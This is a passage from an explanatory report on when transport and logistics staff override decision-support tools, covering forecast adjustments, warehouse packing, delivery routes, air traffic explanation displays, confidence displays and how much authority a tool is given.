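Each cause should leave a different pattern in the records and in what people say. The table lists these patterns. They are inferences from the studies above, and nobody has yet tested them as a whole.

| Cause | In the logs | In interviews | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't predict the tool | Rejection rates differ widely between people at the same desk; some override before the tool has acted | They can't explain its past choices | Show the next action early; teach how it ranks plans |
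| False alarms | Responses to one type of warning slow down, including the correct warnings | They name the warning they ignore | Change the threshold, or remove that warning |
| Absurd mistakes | Acceptance falls after one incident, even for unrelated tasks | Everyone tells the same story | Block impossible plans automatically; explain what failed and what it did not affect |
| Missing local facts | Rejections cluster at one place or type of train, whoever is on duty | They name a fact the tool lacks | Supply the data; give staff a quick way to report errors |
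| Blame | Staff reject unusual plans more, especially after an inquiry | They describe having to justify themselves | Change how the organisation attributes delays |
| Unfamiliarity | Nobody opens the tool during disruptions | They don't know what it offers | Use the same tool for ordinary delays |
| Different style, or dislike of machines | The rejected plan and the chosen one score about the same, or staff accept the same plan from a colleague | "I wouldn't do it that way" | Let staff adjust the plan; leave harmless differences alone |

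It is most useful to compare people facing the same traffic. If every dispatcher rejects the tool's plan at one junction, the tool or its data is probably at fault. If one rejects it and the next accepts it, as at Balfe's workstations, they differ in what they know or believe about the tool. Interviewers learn most by asking about a particular rejection on the screen, because staff who are asked in general terms will repeat the famous stories, some of which may be years old.

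None of these patterns shows that a rejection was wrong. Balfe and colleagues counted every intervention as disuse of ARS, but a signaller who stops it from sending a train into a closed section is doing the job correctly. The first step in separating justified refusals from under-use is to find out what information the controller had that the tool lacked. If that information would have changed the ranking of the plans, the refusal was justified. If the controller relied only on information the tool already had, reviewers need to examine the case further by replaying both plans or asking a panel.

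Switching a tool off is harder to judge, because it rejects good and bad decisions together. Suppose ARS would make 40 decisions in a disrupted hour. Thirty-six would each save half a minute compared with the signaller's own choice, and four would each lose eight minutes. Leaving it on would save 18 minutes and lose 32. A signaller who can't tell which four are bad is right to switch it off, even though nine out of ten of the decisions he discards are good. If a better display let him catch three of the four, leaving it on would save 18 minutes and lose eight, so switching it off would be a mistake.

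## Using override records to tell good overrides from bad ones

Balfe and colleagues had to sit in signalling centres and watch to see when signallers overruled their automation, and they still could not score each intervention. Logistics firms can often identify and score overrides from their own records. The software stores what it recommended and what the planner, packer or driver did instead, and within days or weeks the firm knows how much it sold, how long the packing took or how far the van drove. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) is a published log of this kind, which pairs the planned order of stops with the order drivers followed in two countries.

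Demand forecasts are the easiest to score. Customers buy much the same amount whatever the planner predicted, so the firm can check both the software's forecast and the planner's against the same sales figure. With a route or a stocking decision, the firm sees only the result of the plan it used, just as a railway does. Some firms get round this by randomising, which a warehouse can do thousands of times a day at little risk.

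### What the field studies found

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software forecast the demand for each product, and planners could change the figure if they expected something unusual. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

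*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the same project, broke the errors down by direction. Three of the four companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly.

| Average error, as a share of actual sales | Software's forecast | After the planners' change |
|---|---|---|
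| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

A few very bad changes account for much of the lost accuracy at the manufacturers. When planners there raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. When staff at the retailer raised one, the median error doubled. But they often entered how much they wanted to stock instead of how much they expected to sell, so an entry that was too high was not necessarily a bad forecast. Fildes and colleagues think this practice probably explains much of the bias.

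In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers did not follow the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically taking a larger box instead, and that this slowed packing. They then built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to switch to a larger box and adjusts the instructions beforehand. They tested it on 782,360 packages and 757 workers over two weeks in 2018. Among the packages it targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

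Delivery drivers depart from the plan far more often. In a 2018 student project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared planned and actual routes for a soft drink company in Mexico and the United States. Drivers changed the order of stops on 75% of 55,525 routes. On those routes, the new order was 2.6% longer in straight-line distance, and 12.1% longer in Mexico alone. Li and Phillips conclude that the changes added no economic value, but they measured only distance. A driver who goes slightly further to arrive when someone is there to unload may well save time.

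*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) reports a much larger gap for 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. Couriers' choice of next stop matched the quickest route 47% of the time, and less than 30% when 14 or more parcels remained. By predicted travel time, the median route was 54% longer than the quickest one, and only 6.2% of routes were at least as fast. However, the researchers calculated the quickest routes themselves, ignoring delivery windows, and did not know what navigation tools the couriers had. The 54% therefore doesn't show how much time couriers lost by overriding a tool.

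Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also review experiments in other trades, including one by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Kawaguchi (2021) found that vending-machine agents often ignored advice on what to stock and did no worse as a result.

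### Knowledge, size, habit and optimism

The studies support only parts of the idea that overrides help whenever people know something the tool does not, and that small, habitual or optimistic overrides always hurt.

Extra knowledge does seem to help. Sun and colleagues distinguish "information deviations", in which packers know more than the algorithm and find a better solution, from "complexity deviations", in which they are unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly. The merchants' success with growing products also fits, since the software probably had little sales history for them. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, is the closest of these studies to disruption conditions. It found that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could do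 harm when influenced by pressure from others or poorly designed incentives.

But an override based on real information can still be wrong. The planners studied by Fildes and colleagues mostly changed forecasts because of real events such as promotions, but they could know about a promotion without knowing how it would affect sales. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, about a third of the changes went in the wrong direction and another third went too far. The Shanghai couriers don't appear to have had better information than the model. If they had been avoiding traffic jams that the model didn't account for, their longer routes should have run faster than predicted, but Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such link.

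Small changes to forecasts are often poor, but blocking them can make forecasts less accurate. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast only slightly, sales exceeded the software's figure just 36% of the time, compared with 61% for larger increases. Fildes and colleagues therefore used later data to test the effect of blocking the smallest half of planners' changes. The average error would have risen from 29.8% to 36.0% for forecasts that the manufacturers' planners had lowered, and from 42.5% to 45.1% for those they had raised. The rule removed many useful small reductions and left the large, harmful increases in place.

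Habit is harder to judge because researchers must infer it from a repeated pattern. Couriers favoured nearby stops even when this made the whole route longer. Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. But a driver who always avoids the same street may know that lorries can't turn there. Ignoring advice can also be harmless, as it was for the vending-machine agents.

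The evidence against optimistic changes is stronger, because upward changes did worse than downward ones at both the manufacturers and the retailer. However, it comes largely from one project, and the retailer's stock decisions make its results harder to interpret. The nearest equivalent in a disruption is probably a controller who expects the line or port to reopen early, but none of these studies tested that.

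### Reviewing overrides by reason

To apply these findings, a control room can record why people override the tool, group the overrides by reason and compare the results. It can then correct the tool where the reasons were valid.

The controller should pick a reason from a short list when making the override, with room for a few words of detail. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with a notes field, but planners used it too inconsistently to explain their past changes from it. The German rail assistant described in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) lets dispatchers give an anonymous thumbs up or down. This takes a second and carries little risk of blame, but developers can't learn from a thumbs down what was wrong, and because it is anonymous, they can't ask the dispatcher.

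The log should also include the tool's original plan, the data available at that moment and any estimate the controller used, such as a reopening time. Managers should not use the log to discipline staff, or staff will learn to pick whichever reason gets them into the least trouble.

Amazon's warehouses show how records can become unreliable when staff and managers disagree about a tool. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, some managers ignored software that recommended where staff should work and asked engineers to turn it off. It also reports that, according to internal documents, some sites hid working hours by editing time records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers thought the system handled context poorly. Amazon disputes the story's central premise and says that the problems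 were neither widespread nor persistent and that managers still make the final decision.

Someone other than the controller should then sort the overrides, ideally before seeing how they turned out. This person checks whether the fact the controller cited was true and whether the tool lacked it. "Local knowledge" is too broad a category, because it can cover both a closed gate and a controller's dislike of the motorway.

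Judging an override requires comparing the dispatcher's plan with the tool's plan for the same load. If overridden loads arrive 20 hours late on average and accepted ones 12 hours late, the overrides may still have helped, because dispatchers tend to step in on the difficult loads. According to one of Amazon's planning documents, the company could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. The car-parts retailer took a milder approach and followed the tool in a random 15% of cases. A freight office could do the same with low-stakes loads and use replays for the rest.

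Comparing individuals' overrides is also useful if there are enough cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An average over all the judges would not have shown that the other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm.

Finally, developers build the valid reasons for overrides into the tool. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that does this for log transport, where planners had spent one to two hours a day changing routes to fit informal conventions. The system learns these conventions and adds a penalty for breaking them. Planners then see the original and adjusted plans, and can choose or edit either one.

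A system that learns from override records could pick up bad habits along with good rules, so the good overrides should be separated from the bad ones first. A firm may still accommodate a bad habit if fighting it would cost more, as Alibaba did with the larger boxes.

### Sixty overrides after a port closure

Suppose a storm closes a container port for four days. For each of 300 loads, a tool recommends using another port, sending the load by rail or waiting. Freight dispatchers accept 240 recommendations and override 60. Reviewers later replay the tool's plan and the dispatcher's plan for each overridden load and count the hours of delay that the override saved.

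| Recorded reason | Overrides | Better than the tool's plan | Average hours saved | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lacked a fact about the site or load | 18 | 15 | 9 | 162 |
| Customer had changed its priorities | 12 | 8 | 3 | 36 |
| Port expected to reopen early | 14 | 3 | −11 | −154 |
| Usual route | 10 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| No reason given | 6 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| All | 60 | 33 | 0.3 | 18 |

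Two groups of overrides saved 198 hours and the other three lost 180, so a manager who looked only at the bottom row would think that overriding the tool made almost no difference.

Most of the 18 overrides in the top row concerned refrigerated containers, which the tool had assigned to a terminal with no free power points. Adding the power points to the tool's data should fix this. Reviewers should also search the 240 accepted recommendations for the same fault. Any refrigerated containers they find there that were sent to that terminal are probably cases of over-reliance, which the override log could not have recorded.

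The result for customers' priorities is less certain. Eight successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 86%, even if the loads are independent. The firm might add a field for urgent loads, since that takes little work, but it should keep recording the outcomes.

The 14 dispatches that waited for the port look like strong evidence of optimism, but they all depended on one guess. Had the port reopened after two days, most of them would have looked clever. Suppose that an early reopening would have saved an average of 13 hours per load, compared with the 11 hours lost in the actual closure. Waiting was then the better choice if the chance of an early reopening was above

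$$\frac{11}{11 + 13} \approx 46\%$$

If the port authority had put that chance at 20%, the dispatchers should have expected to lose about six hours per load by waiting. The control room could agree on one estimate of the reopening time, enter it in the tool and recalculate all the plans, so that dispatchers don't have to guess the time for each load.

The ten overrides in favour of the usual route lost only two hours each. Before discouraging such overrides, a reviewer should ask the dispatchers why they prefer that route, because the reason may be another missing fact.

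### What carries over to a disruption

Override success rates from ordinary weeks can be badly misleading during a disruption, even if staff are equally skilled in both. Suppose dispatchers reject 60% of bad recommendations and 10% of good ones. In an ordinary week, when 5% of recommendations are bad, only 24% of their overrides are right. During a closure, when 30% are bad, 72% of their overrides are right. A firm that restricted overrides because about three-quarters were wrong in ordinary weeks would also be restricting them during closures, when most would be right.

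The dispatchers' skill may change too, and the field studies give mixed evidence on how. The retailer's managers added the most value when data were limited or uncertainty was high, which suggests that people have more to contribute in a disruption. But couriers strayed further from the quickest route when they had more parcels left, and Li and Phillips found that drivers on routes with more customers made worse changes. A closure brings uncertainty, complexity and pressure at once, so nobody can predict from these results whether dispatchers' skill would improve or decline.

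There is little direct evidence from freight disruptions. Fildes, Sun, Li and Phillips, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied forecasts, parcels and delivery rounds, and none reports separate results for a canal closure or a port strike. Their findings can suggest which reasons to record, but they can't be used to predict the success rate of a dispatcher diverting ships' cargo.

Physical facts carry over best, since a terminal without power points can't take refrigerated containers in any week. Learned conventions are less dependable, because a rule against using a distant port may make sense only while the nearer one is open. A tool that penalises breaking conventions may therefore need a lower penalty during a closure, and someone needs the authority to change it.

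Each closure should also count as one event, however many loads it affects, because all the plans share the same weather, reopening date and shortage of lorries. Three hundred recommendations from one storm can reveal a missing fact within a day. But to learn whether dispatchers are generally too hopeful about reopening times, a firm would need records from many closures and would probably have to pool them with other firms.

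## Choosing what the tool should explain

In the port example, the tool assigned refrigerated containers to a terminal with no free power points, and reviewers discovered the fault from the override log only after the storm. An on-screen note that the tool had not checked for power points would have warned every dispatcher at the time. Such a note is an explanation, which here means anything the tool shows about why it recommends something, how sure it is or what it left out. Explanations can help people spot a bad recommendation, but some only make it more convincing.

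### One decision explained in six ways

Suppose at 08:10 an express and a stopping train are waiting to enter a single-track section that ends at a station. The express is late, and many signallers would send it first because it is faster. The tool recommends sending the stopping train first.

| What the tool explains | What the signaller would see |
|---|---|
| Factors behind the recommendation | Platform 2 occupied (60%), stopping train on time (25%), express already late (15%) |
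| Predicted effects | Stopping train arrives 08:18, on time. Express arrives 08:21, 7 minutes late |
| Confidence | 82% |
| Known limits | Less accurate when a line or platform is closed |
| Constraints it ignored | Not checked: crew hours, bus connections |
| Why it rejected the obvious alternative | Express first: must wait for platform 2 until 08:20. Express gains 1 minute, stopping train loses 9 |

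Now suppose the train in platform 2 left early and the tool's data is out of date. The express should go first after all. A signaller who reads the bottom row can glance at the track diagram, see that platform 2 is empty and reject the recommendation. The list of factors also includes the platform, but the signaller has to work out why that factor favours the stopping train. The predicted arrival times look reasonable, and the 82% gives the signaller nothing to check.

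Another weakness of listing factors is that those with the most weight in a model may mean little to the person using it. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that showed air traffic controllers coloured bars for the factors that lengthened or shortened a predicted take-off delay. Controllers preferred one of the three methods tried for calculating the bars, but criticised all three because the factors had little relevance to their work.

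### Air traffic controllers preferred the plain answer

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) compared three displays for a tool that separates aircraft on conflicting courses. The tool uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. The score depends on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller has to give.

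The simplest display, the "black box", showed only the recommended turns, their order and the smallest distance that would separate the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come too close to another. The storyboard showed the solution in steps, along with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller waited.

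The researchers tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work as controllers. (These numbers are reversed in the paper's abstract.) For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, looked at the display for 30 to 60 seconds and drew the solution they would use. They then rated how well they understood the tool's solution and whether they agreed with it. After using each display in one practice scenario and two more, they rated its usability and acceptability, their trust in it and its likely effect on their work.

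Participants understood the tool's solution better with the black box than with the storyboard (p = .030). They also found the black box more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Students liked the look of the heat map, but six of the ten favoured the black box for future use, while three favoured the heat map and one the storyboard.

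The published average ratings are less dependable than these results. Nearly all of them are multiples of one ninth, such as 4.11 and 3.78. Averaging 21 whole-number ratings cannot produce these values, so the averages probably come from only nine people.

Controllers worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen, and that they would lose track of other traffic while reading the storyboard. They found both explanations less useful in complex conflicts, where they most wanted the tool's help. Hurter and colleagues therefore recommend leaving explanations out of urgent decisions and using them in training and debriefing. The interviews show that this advice fits controllers' preferences, but the researchers report no scores for the solutions participants drew, so it is unknown whether a display that controllers disliked would have helped them catch a bad recommendation.

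### Less mental effort with the heat map

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) compared the heat map with the black box and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its participants match the earlier group in number, age, sex and occupation, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same 21 people. The later paper therefore does not count as a repetition of the experiment.

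Participants wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity through eight electrodes. The researchers estimated mental workload as

$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{theta activity at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha activity further back}}$$

because theta waves tend to increase, and alpha waves to decrease, as people work harder. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = .034), by about the same amount for experts and students. The experts therefore seem to have made less mental effort with a display that none of them preferred.

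This is the clearest difference between what people liked and what the researchers measured, but the researchers measured mental effort, not performance. The heat map may have made the conflict easier to understand, or it may have encouraged people to think less about it. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how good the decisions were, and Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. Participants expected the two displays to affect their work about equally (p = .620).

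The papers also contradict each other. Both combine the same two ratings: how much participants liked the display and whether they wanted to use the tool again. Hurter and colleagues report higher ratings for the black box, whereas Cartocci and colleagues report higher ratings for the heat map (p = .048). The project has published its data, so anyone could recalculate the averages. For now, the earlier result is more believable because it agrees with the interviews.

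### MAHALO: explanations can reveal disagreement

MAHALO, another European project, tested explanations together with similarity of strategy, which is how closely a recommendation matches the controller's own way of solving the problem. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

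Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts without the tool. Four to six weeks later, they faced two of these conflicts again, now with a recommendation. It came from a model of that controller's own habits, a model of the group's habits, or an algorithm that looked for the best solution regardless of habit. The researchers also varied the explanation, showing a line for the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the line and diagram with a text that included the distance the tool was aiming to keep between the aircraft. Each controller faced both conflicts nine times, once with each combination of source and explanation.

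The researchers recorded whether controllers accepted or changed each recommendation, how quickly they responded and how much they changed the planned distance between the aircraft. Controllers also rated their workload, how much they agreed with the recommendation, how well they understood it and how similar it was to their own solution.

Similarity affected how much controllers agreed with the recommendations, but not always in the same direction. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with the personal and group recommendations than with the optimised one (both p < .001). In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised recommendation than with the personal (p = .028) or group (p = .021) recommendation.

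This may be partly because the personal models were based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised algorithm also gave different advice in the two countries, because its target separation between aircraft was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden.

The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when they saw more. Westin and colleagues convincingly argue that this is because controllers who can see the tool's target distance can compare it with the distance they prefer. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers who usually kept about the same distance as the optimised algorithm changed its plan by a median of 0 nautical miles, while those who usually kept a different distance changed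 it by a median of 2.57 (p < .001).

The explanation gave controllers a better basis for deciding, but a manager who wanted a higher acceptance rate would call the result a failure. The researchers did not score the recommendations as better or worse than the controllers' own plans, so the experiment does not show whether the controllers decided well and gives no rate of over-reliance or under-use.

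In the project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) advise designers to focus on explaining cases where the person and the tool disagree. They suggest that when time is short, the tool should show only the distance it is aiming for. They also conclude that a tool needs no explanation as long as it is doing the right thing, but this is little help to a controller who has to find out whether the tool is right.

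Controllers seem to want explanations most when they have to justify a decision. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary tool and 11 possible reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight wanted one when writing a report, and seven when justifying a decision to a supervisor. Yet they ranked these two reasons as the least important of the 11 and safety as the most important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. A supplier that asked controllers only whether they wanted explanations could build a tool whose explanations help mainly with writing reports and justifying decisions.

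Four of the eight participants wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the tool, and only one wanted an explanation when they agreed with it. But agreement is weak evidence that a plan is sound. If the signaller and the tool use the same out-of-date entry for platform 2, they will agree on a plan that is wrong.

### Do explanations calibrate trust?

The argument for explanations is that they let people see faulty reasoning. If that is right, people should reject more bad recommendations and accept more good ones, so both over-reliance and under-use should fall. The opposing argument is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is generally competent. They would then accept more recommendations, good and bad, which would reduce under-use but increase over-reliance.

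In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

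Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. A bonus for correct answers also affected over-reliance. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

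The two results are compatible if an explanation helps only when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than redoing the work. Someone shown a route through a maze can check whether it crosses a wall much faster than they could solve the maze. Highlighted words in a review don't save this effort, because the reader still has to read the rest to know whether they are representative.

The earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile can be extended to cover explanations. Let *d* be the share of bad recommendations that a check catches, *p* the chance that the recommendation is bad, *L* the delay in minutes that a bad one would cause, and *c* the cost of the check in minutes. Checking is worthwhile when

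$$d \, p \, L > c$$

With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the earlier one-minute check was worthwhile only if a bad plan would lose more than about 63 minutes. If an explanation cuts the check to ten seconds and the check still catches 80% of bad recommendations, the threshold falls to about ten minutes. But if the ten-second check catches only 10% of them, the threshold rises to 83 minutes, and people would do better to ignore the explanation. Explanations therefore have to be quick to check and help people find the error.

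This may also explain why the air traffic experts disliked the heat map. A qualified controller can resolve a conflict between two aircraft quickly, so an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read saves no work. More complex conflicts take longer to resolve, but they also make the displays harder to read. Explanations would then be most useful for a large plan that depends on a few easily checked facts, such as a new timetable for 14 trains based on one repair estimate. This is a hypothesis, because neither Bansal nor Vasconcelos tested transport staff, and none of the air traffic studies measured how long a check took or how many bad plans it caught.

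More recent work has not settled the dispute. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw the same kinds of explanation, but five groups received different introductions. Some groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction. Only this disclosure affected how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, and only when they rated individual cases.

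The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust in each case, while the particular cases they saw explained about 31%. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the correct diagnoses. They rated their trust but did not decide what to do with the advice, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject much of this approach. They object to "post-hoc" explanations, in which a second, simpler model approximates a complex one. They argue that a simpler model that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, while one that doesn't may misrepresent how the original reached its answer. They would rather have experts test the AI's output against known facts and real results.

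The objection that an explanation may misstate the model's reasoning is strong against lists of factors for learned models. It is weaker against optimisation software, which can report its actual rules and weights. It does not apply to explanations that direct people to a fact about the railway. A signaller who looks at platform 2 is checking the plan itself, so an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning does much less harm.

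### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence display is quick to read and can help people decide which recommendations to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. Pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

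Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of display in *Beyond Predictions*, but with members of the public. Their 272 participants guessed whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the rest had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of those with help saw only the AI's answer, and some also knew its overall accuracy. Others saw its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy for similar people.

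People made better decisions when they saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people. Both figures helped them judge when to trust the AI, and the accuracy figure seemed slightly better. It also has a clearer meaning, because "right in 41 of 50 similar cases" describes past results. A confidence score may not mean what people assume. The 64% in Josyula's design, for example, reflected an older algorithm's preferences.

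An AI's confidence figure can itself be wrong, and Behzad and colleagues included such cases in their test. The AI made eight errors, four with a suitably low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Participants also learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the figure, but controllers seldom get such feedback.

A tool's stated confidence is most likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, which is when people most need it. A learned model calculates confidence from past cases, and a blocked line may resemble few of them. Suppose a tool shows 90% confidence for 100 recommendations during routine delays, and 90 are right. It also shows 90% for 20 recommendations during blockages, but only 12 are right. Across all 120, 85% are right, so the display looks nearly accurate. But a controller who sees 90% during a blockage expects two bad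 recommendations in 20 and gets eight. A control room should therefore compare stated confidence with results separately for disruptions, even if it has to pool cases over a long period.

Designers can also show how closely a situation resembles the cases the tool was trained on. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one score showed the AI's prediction and another showed how closely the image resembled its training images. In one case, the first score was 98 out of 100 and the second only 11. A disruption tool could similarly show "only 3 past cases like this" beside its recommendation, or replace the percentage with that warning. This would at least prompt the controller to check, but a similarity score can miss the difference that matters, such as a repair crew stuck in traffic.

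### How much rail research has tested

Rail studies provide very little evidence on which explanation to choose. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched four databases for studies of AI support in control rooms and analysed 25 recent ones that dealt with explanation, trust or situational awareness. Seven covered explanation and two concerned railways. Only one, by Sobrie and Verschelde (2024), covered explanation in railways.

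According to Mancuso and colleagues, Sobrie and Verschelde used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They also held interviews about whether the explanations were relevant and how they affected trust and understanding. The review therefore contains at most one rail study that tried explanations on working controllers, and its evidence comes from interviews, which cannot show whether an explanation helps people reject bad plans. The review's search required the term "control room" or a close variant, so it could have missed studies of signalling or dispatching that use other words.

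Balfe and colleagues' findings on automatic route setting are a reason to try showing the tool's next action. However, the researchers compared signallers who already differed and did not test a new display.

### Choosing by time and by error

The table lists suggestions for what the tool should show, depending on how much time the controller has and which error the control room needs to prevent. They are inferences from the studies above, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

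| Time to decide | To prevent over-reliance | To prevent under-use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | The one fact the plan depends on, and a warning if the case is unfamiliar | The main benefit, such as "saves 8 minutes" |
| 10 to 60 seconds | The constraints the tool ignored | Why it rejected the obvious alternative |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Predicted effects, with the uncertain estimates marked so the controller can change them | Predicted effects of the tool's plan and the controller's own, side by side |
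| Hours, or after the shift | Known limits and past errors in similar cases | The factors and their weights, with examples from recent shifts |

A signaller with one minute to decide should not have to read a full explanation, so the tool should immediately show its recommendation and the fact it depends on. A "Why?" button, suggested by one of the controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study, can open the rest. People who already agree with the tool are unlikely to press that button, so warnings about missing constraints and unfamiliar conditions should appear on the main screen.

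The control room should add a confidence figure only if its own records show that the figure is accurate during disruptions. It should also be careful with claims such as "saves 8 minutes", because they make a recommendation more attractive without giving the controller anything to check. Such claims suit a tool that has a good record but is often ignored by staff. If staff already accept too many of the tool's recommendations, the claims will probably increase over-reliance.

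None of these explanations helps when the tool misses a conflict, because there is no recommendation to explain. A permanently displayed list of what the tool is not monitoring, such as a section of track with a failed sensor, can at least show staff where to check for conflicts themselves. Designers can also offer several options with evidence for and against each, or make people think before they see the advice, but these methods change how people reach a decision as well as what they see.

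Before installing an explanation, a control room can test it in a simulator with a mixture of good and bad recommendations. Half the staff see the explanation and half do not, and an evaluator compares how often each group accepts bad recommendations (over-reliance) and rejects good ones (under-use). If under-use falls but over-reliance rises, the explanation is probably making staff more willing to accept recommendations instead of helping them check. Asking staff which version they prefer would not reveal this.

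## Deciding who decides, in what order and by when

An explanation affects what a controller knows about a recommendation, but the tool's authority determines what happens if the controller does nothing. If a dispatcher is on the telephone when a new plan arrives, a tool that needs approval will leave the old timetable running, while one that can act without approval will switch to the new plan.

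### From informing to acting alone

| What the tool does | If the controller does nothing | Over-reliance | Under-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs: shows delays and conflicts but no plan | The old plan continues | Low, but staff may miss any conflict the tool misses | High, because staff have to find a plan themselves |
| Proposes one plan | The old plan continues | High if accepting is easier than checking | Low if the tool has a good record |
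| Proposes several plans | The old plan continues | Lower than with one plan | Somewhat higher, and reading takes time |
| Acts unless vetoed | The tool's plan goes ahead | Highest, because silence counts as acceptance | Low, unless staff switch the tool off |
| Acts alone | The tool's plan goes ahead | Nobody accepts individual plans, so every bad one runs | None, unless staff switch the tool off |

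Experiments with laypeople support the first three rows, and the last two are inferences. British automatic route setting belongs in the fourth row.

One control room can use several of these arrangements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, concludes that no single division of work suits every situation.

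*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes some options that railways and air traffic services are considering. In a highly automated rail system, software would detect a problem, choose a new plan and carry it out, while supervisors adjusted settings such as train priorities. In a joint system, the dispatcher could also propose a plan and ask the tool to check it. An air traffic tool could advise supervisors when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that controllers manage. It might act only with the supervisor's consent, or make the change and let the supervisor revise it afterwards. These are proposals, so they don't show how well any arrangement would work.

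### Person first or tool first

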